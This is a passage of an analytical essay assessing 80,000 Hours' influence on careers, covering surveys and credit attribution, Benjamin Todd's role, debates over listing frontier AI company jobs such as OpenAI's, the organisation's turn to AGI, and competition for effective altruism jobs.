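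Respondents first answered an open question about what had most increased the good they could expect to do, compared with peers from a similar background, and picked their top four factors. They then rated 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups. An item earned 1 point for having helped slightly, 3 for having helped and 10 for having helped a lot, with matching negative scores for hindrance. 80,000 Hours was among the top influences by several ways of counting, along with CEA, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer.

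How close 80,000 Hours came to first place depended on the question. Local groups came first or tied with it on the open questions, but dropped to fourth or seventh when respondents saw the list. In a sample of 50 people, about a fifth gave inconsistent answers to the two parts, so Open Philanthropy recommended giving the different measures about equal weight. No item on the list received more than 10% of the points. About 62% of the top factors in the open answers were neither listed items nor particular people, and many of them were circumstances or traits, such as a supportive family or an open-minded temperament.

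The foundation funded 80,000 Hours and knew who had given which answer, so some respondents may have been kinder to organisations it supported, although the survey form urged them to criticise freely. The foundation also had a reason to want accurate results, since they were meant to guide its grants. The survey's sample is a bigger limitation. Rose calls the results mainly "data about success stories", with very little on people who set out towards this work and left, or who never started.

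None of these surveys specifically sampled AI safety staff. The closest evidence comes from interviews with technical AI safety researchers. Three named 80,000 Hours' writing as especially important in their decision to enter the field, and three named *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on AI risk. All the researchers knew of effective altruism or the related rationalist community, and most were active in at least one. This fits other evidence that 80,000 Hours is usually one influence among several.

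### Dividing the credit

Asking "would this have happened without us?" can mislead when several influences are at work. The 2018 notes give the example of Sally, who makes a career change worth 50 units of good after Group A spends 49 hours helping her and Group B spends one. If she needed both groups, the change would be worth nothing without either one, so the test credits each group with all 50 units. Together they claim 100 units for a change worth 50, and B gets as much credit for one hour as A gets for 49.

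Now suppose that help from either group would have been enough. If A had not helped, B would still have brought about the change, so A's effect is 50 − 50 = 0. B's effect is also 0, so neither group gets credit even though the change needed one of them. 80,000 Hours admitted that its system was not ideal and said it had found major drawbacks in every alternative it had considered.

Most real cases mix the two. Kenton had the career guide, an adviser, interested colleagues and at least two research supervisors. If each was necessary, each could be credited with his whole career in AI safety. If the community would have brought him in anyway, 80,000 Hours can claim credit for perhaps a year or two. Staff did reduce their scores for the chance that a person would have moved anyway or a few years later, sometimes by 80% or more and sometimes by 20% or less. This discount deals with the second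 problem but not the double counting, because another group could apply the same discount and still claim the remaining credit.

The Open Philanthropy survey used a cruder rule. When a respondent credited 80,000 Hours' coaching, the foundation usually gave half the credit to the organisation and half to the individual coach. This keeps the total credit from exceeding the value of the career change, though nothing in particular supports an even split.

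In the discussion of 80,000 Hours' review of 2021 and 2022, Brenton Mayer, who was responsible for the organisation's impact evaluation until late 2022, listed further faults in the measure it had built from in-depth case studies. He considered this the closest it had come to a single measure of its impact. The results arrive years late and take hundreds of hours to put together. Raters often disagree about the same case, and one rater may score it differently at another time. Staff question people directly in most cases, so people may give the answers they think the interviewer wants. Outsiders can't check the cases because the organisation can't publish them. Mayer also thought the measure captured only a small fraction of the organisation's impact and left out side effects on other people, so not all of the errors overstate that impact.

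As of March 2023, 80,000 Hours had not repeated the case studies since 2020, and the foundation had not repeated its survey. The best evidence on individual careers therefore predates the large growth in advertising and the turn to AGI.

There is hardly any evidence on people the advice harmed. 80,000 Hours began formally recording negative career changes in 2018 and had found five by the end of the year. It scored four of them at −1 and one at −10, and thought there were probably more. A person who spent two years retraining for AI safety, found no job and stopped reading the newsletter would be unlikely to appear in any of these sources.

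### How much of this was Todd

Few of the figures separate Todd's influence from that of the organisation he ran, but those for his TEDx talk do. Among people with 10-point plan changes, 1 of 29 in 2017 and none of 22 in 2018 said they had first found 80,000 Hours through the talk. The effective altruism community accounted for 10 people in 2017 and 8 in 2018, and Peter Singer for 3 each year. In this small sample, then, Todd's public speaking brought in very few of the people who later made a large change.

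How people first found the organisation is a narrow measure of an author's influence, though, because they may find a site through a friend and then spend months reading what he wrote. Of 39 people with 10-point changes in 2018, 21 said reading the organisation's online research had mattered most in causing their change, and 12 said advising. Of 13 with 100-point changes recorded in 2017 and 2018, 5 named advising, 4 a conversation with someone in the community, and only 2 the research. Reading seems to have mattered most for the smaller or earlier changes. Todd was also only one of several people who wrote the research.

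The career guide is the text most closely connected with Todd. In 2018, staff thought it too basic for the people they most wanted to reach. They deprioritised it in April 2019 and later marked it as out of date. But in the 2022 survey, more than a quarter of those who had found 80,000 Hours in 2021 or 2022 and made a criteria-based change said the guide had influenced them. People with more impressive changes were also more likely to mention it. Staff concluded that they might have underrated the guide and released a second edition in 2023. New newsletter sign-ups were 212% higher in the month after the launch than in the month before, and weekly time spent on the site rose by about 30% over the first six months. The 2022 survey is better evidence of the guide's influence than these figures, because the organisation was also spending heavily on advertising in that period and a newsletter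 sign-up doesn't show that someone changed career.

Todd may also have influenced people by talking to them. 80,000 Hours staff recorded ten 100-point career changes in 2018. They thought that content and advice like that of their existing programmes contributed a good deal to about half of them, as opposed to personal contact with the founders. Conversations with Todd or MacAskill could therefore have mattered a great deal in up to five of these important changes. 80,000 Hours did not publish which founder was involved in each case, or how many of those people went into AI.

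## Disputes over where people were sent

A career change that 80,000 Hours caused is a gain only if the person does more good in the new job than in the old one. Critics within effective altruism and AI safety have often doubted that this happens. They have argued longest about jobs at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models.

### Jobs at frontier AI companies

In May 2023 an EA Forum commenter who goes by Remmelt emailed 80,000 Hours about non-safety roles at these companies on its job board. Remmelt raised the issue again publicly in February 2024. 80,000 Hours had listed the roles deliberately. Benjamin Hilton replied on its behalf that working at such a company could be the best step for some readers "even in non-safety roles". He had argued earlier that people learn a lot on a fast-growing, high-performing team and gain an impressive credential.

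In July 2024 another forum member, Raemon, called on 80,000 Hours to drop OpenAI from its job board altogether. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. According to Raemon, it delivered far less and then disbanded the team. It had also pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and several people who left said they had lost confidence in how it would behave as AGI approached. Raemon accepted that some people might do useful work there, but argued that they would need unusual skill and a good knowledge of the company, which a public job board cannot screen for.

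Barnes, who manages the job board, agreed that OpenAI had behaved manipulatively and said he had lost confidence in its commitment to safety. He replied that listing a role does not mean endorsing the employer, and that he had already narrowed the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. He defended the security roles by arguing that even a reckless company should not let its models leak to competitors. Raemon called this position reasonable but still weakly disagreed.

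They continued to disagree more about alignment research. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that one OpenAI job advertised as safety work was ordinary work on more capable models. Barnes relied on the company's description of the team, and said he would change his mind if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year. Critics answered that OpenAI had broken clear promises, so its job descriptions were poor evidence. Barnes reworded the note beside the listings, and a later version linked to concerns about how the company treated its staff.

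Barnes's argument is stronger for security roles, because it holds even if the company is as bad as Raemon thinks. It is weaker for research roles, where it depends on the company's own account of them. It is also hard to separate a role from its employer on a job board whose tagline calls its jobs "handpicked" for tackling the world's most pressing problems. One commenter said he would reconsider if a survey found that fewer than 10% of users took a listing as an endorsement.

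The dispute also concerns who would otherwise fill the post. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours says there is only a weak case for taking a harmful job on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. An employer who offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the runner-up, and frontier AI companies' high salaries suggest that they are short of talent. Another good applicant therefore adds to the work that gets done, which favors applying if the work makes AI safer but counts against it if the work brings dangerous systems closer.

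An anonymous expert quoted in the same article defended even "capabilities" work, which makes models more powerful. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would add only 1/6,000 to the effort. That person might later use what they learned to do much more for safety, where one newcomer added about 1/300 in 2022. The comparison counts all 6,000 authors equally, though 80,000 Hours thinks people who scale up the largest models speed up progress most. The organisation is wary of the expert's reasoning because people could use it to justify unethical acts, but does not rule it out.

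Another critic asked what a listing adds when OpenAI is already the best-known AI company. Someone who learns of its vacancies only from 80,000 Hours is unlikely to know enough to help there, but a person who already knows of them and is hesitating might take the listing as approval and apply. The number of placements does not measure how often either happens.

80,000 Hours has become more cautious since Hilton's reply. Koehler (2024) posted a revised version of the article that August and wrote that events since June 2023 had made the organisation more concerned about people working at these companies. 80,000 Hours now tells readers to avoid most non-safety roles there, including sales, marketing and operations, unless they trust the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed.

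The psychologist Geoffrey Miller regards safety research at these companies as cover for reckless development. In a later exchange with him, Barnes said the board's policy was not to post "capabilities roles at the frontier companies". The board's listings in November 2026 fit that description. Barnes also said he would not list a harmful job even in the hope that a reader would do less harm in it than the next applicant, because he thought that "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger".

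Todd's own answer on whether to work at AI companies, given on The Cognitive Revolution in May 2026, was "it's complicated". He said the companies have some of the strongest alignment research teams and are well placed to use the results in their products, though outside groups such as Redwood Research have also done important work. He told listeners to question their motives if they concluded that the best way to help was to take a highly paid job at a famous company. He said anyone who takes such a job should have a concrete plan, write down in advance what would make them reconsider, and keep friends who will challenge them.

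Todd also thinks most people cannot last more than a couple of years at a company whose mission they disagree with. He pointed out that nearly everyone at OpenAI who was especially worried about safety had left. He therefore thinks most people should choose an employer they agree with, but he would find it frightening if nobody worried about safety worked at the leading companies. He traces much of the disagreement to how likely people think catastrophe is. Those who expect alignment research to fail want an indefinite pause in AI development, and they think working at one of these companies is useless or harmful.

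### The concentration on AI

When 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AGI in March 2025, it admitted that other fields would become more neglected and called the decision a bet that might fail. A commenter named Rocky thought the AGI work was valuable but wanted it done under a new name, with at least a small version of the old 80,000 Hours continuing alongside it. The organisation had spent 13 years building its advice, search rankings and readers' trust, and Rocky doubted that smaller projects could replace these soon. Rocky added that if transformative AI was five years away, specialists in nuclear risk and biosecurity needed to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast.

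A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate AI website and might still build one, but first had to decide how to use its existing staff and website, which did not reflect the urgency its staff felt. He said the older articles would stay online, and work on nuclear or biological risks would remain in scope where it affected how the arrival of AGI went. He accepted that the narrower focus might lose some of the traditional audience, which could even reduce the organisation's effect on AI.

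Keeping old articles online only partly answers Rocky's criticism, because career advice goes out of date and the job board has since stopped listing senior roles in three other fields. 80,000 Hours referred readers to two smaller advice groups, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. These referrals are more useful to people who have already chosen a cause than to those who would once have come to 80,000 Hours to choose one.

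Another objection is that 80,000 Hours could have a large influence on someone's career and still do no good, if it drew them away from work in another field that was just as valuable. For example, a malaria researcher might be ten times better at malaria research than she would be at AI safety. If, as Todd estimates, work on AI risk is about 100 times as valuable as the best global health work, moving would still multiply her impact by ten. But if AI risk is ten times harder to reduce than he assumes, she would gain nothing and lose the time she spent retraining. If it is 100 times harder, she would lose nine-tenths of her impact.

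Todd's advice on personal fit is meant to prevent such mistakes, and according to the March 2025 announcement, not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI. But the advice protects only those who take it in, and a reader who arrives through a video about AI catastrophe might not reach it.

Some insiders also worry that the movement will stop checking whether AI still deserves first place. The post *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a retreat devoted almost entirely to technical AI safety and AI policy, and treats 80,000 Hours' new strategy as the clearest sign of a wider trend. It argues that comparing problems was the core of both the organisation and the movement. Koehler replied that more research comparing causes would be welcome, but that it is hard to stay open to changing course while pursuing the current one with enough focus to succeed. In *Why I think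 building EA is important for making AI go well*, 80,000 Hours' web programme director argues that the web team should keep teaching the movement's ideas and ways of thinking.

Teaching people to compare causes is useful, but it does not replace comparing them. An organisation that has nearly stopped researching other fields will find it harder to notice if one of them overtakes AI as a priority. In March 2025, the organisation had not yet worked out which signs would show that its new strategy was failing.

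### More applicants than jobs

Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why each new role on the job board seems to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials if the most pressing problems are short of people. Barnes answered that many impressive applicants lack the skills or knowledge of the field that a role requires, and that an organisation may need more people without having enough managers to train and supervise them.

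Nick replied that an employer with 300 good applicants will naturally choose the one who needs the least training, but that this is no sign of a shortage. When technology companies were really short of staff during the pandemic, they hired people who did not quite fit and trained them. Nick argued that if managers are the bottleneck, funders should pay for more of them. Another commenter compared the advice to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers, leaving the rest with no reason to care that the advertisement was technically true. The commenter was happy for the advertising to continue if it included the number of tacos available.

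The figures support the applicants' account of the competition. Siobhan Ball (2025), in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, described applying for about 25 roles, most of which drew 300 to 400 applicants and one more than 1,200. A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied that five hiring rounds she had run there drew between 91 and 137 applicants each. If each round filled one post, an average applicant had slightly less than a 1% chance. These figures cover jobs in effective altruism generally. They also overstate the competition, since one commenter said that more than 800 of the 1,200 applications were worthless.

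There is less data on AI safety alone. On June 17, 2026, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), a small personal project, counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations, excluding the frontier companies. Only 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes admission to one programme as nearly as competitive as admission to Harvard. Barnes estimated that employers in effective altruism make more than 80% of senior hires without advertising the post, so experienced people with no contacts in the field would never see most senior openings.

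Employers also have trouble hiring. Animal Advocacy Careers found that organisations had to re-advertise 18% of its highest-impact roles, compared with 2.5% of the others. Those figures come from animal welfare, but in May 2026 the host of The Cognitive Revolution told Todd that METR, which tests AI models, was desperate for staff.

In a survey that another commenter cited in Ball's discussion, the median estimate of the difference in value between a first-choice candidate and the runner-up was $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. The job board's figures lack this comparison, but by Ball's count only seven people answered the survey. One critic pointed out that respondents had probably seen their first choice at work and could only imagine how the runner-up would have done, and that hiring tests are so imprecise that a second round might have picked someone else.

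Even if the true gap is much smaller, an employer can benefit from a large pool of applicants while nearly all of them get nothing. Barnes's explanation is therefore plausible, but it doesn't answer the complaint about honesty. Many readers take "We need more people" to be about job openings, when it is a claim about the problem. Todd and the advisers warn that the competition is severe, but a reader may see the appeal long before the warning.

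### Critics outside the movement

The critics discussed so far named 80,000 Hours because they wanted it to change, while those outside effective altruism mostly target the movement as a whole. In a 2015 essay in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan objected to the movement's individualism. She argued that its members ask what one person can add while taking other people's behaviour and existing institutions as given. She was also sceptical of its turn to AI. Her essay focused mainly on MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, and she wrote it before 80,000 Hours ranked AI first.

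Her first point applies well to the ranking method, which estimates the good done by one extra person. That estimate is useful to a reader, who controls only one career. It is less suitable for an organisation with an audience of millions, because if thousands of people follow the same advice, each newcomer adds less than the calculation assumed. The charge that the movement ignores institutions applies less well to Todd's current advice. He recommends government work and favours preparing for an international pause, perhaps of a year, when AI could begin to accelerate its own development.

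Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Both are about the movement, but 80,000 Hours has ties of the kind Williams objects to, since it sends people to work at AI companies. It also discloses, in its article on whether to work at them, that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

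These ties are a good reason to check the advice, but they do not show that it is wrong. The organisation restricted its OpenAI listings when the evidence became unfavourable to the company, and the same article warns that most jobs at frontier companies speed up the development of dangerous systems. Anthropic would be a harder test, because the personal and financial ties are closer there.

Other critics think effective altruism has too much power over AI policy and AI safety. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration had attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom", while critics of the administration called this a distraction from growing public concern about AI. Rao (2026) treats the movement's hold on AI safety as a second problem besides AI itself in *EA Safety*. Neither criticism is specifically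 about the people 80,000 Hours has helped into policy jobs, but under an administration hostile to the movement, a known connection to it could hurt someone's chances of getting a post in Washington.

The most damaging example for the career advice itself is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, whose career was outside AI. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, begins the case against the movement with Bankman-Fried, who had lunch with MacAskill in 2012 and took moral advice from him. 80,000 Hours presented him as a model of earning to give. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and the organisation has said it regrets promoting him.

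MacAskill, not Todd, advised Bankman-Fried. The case, though not directly about AI jobs, shows how badly 80,000 Hours could misjudge an apparent success from outside. Bankman-Fried's wealth and donations were public, but the fraud was hidden inside his company. Similarly, when someone takes a safety job at an AI company, outsiders can see the job title and the team's description, but usually not what the work contributes to.
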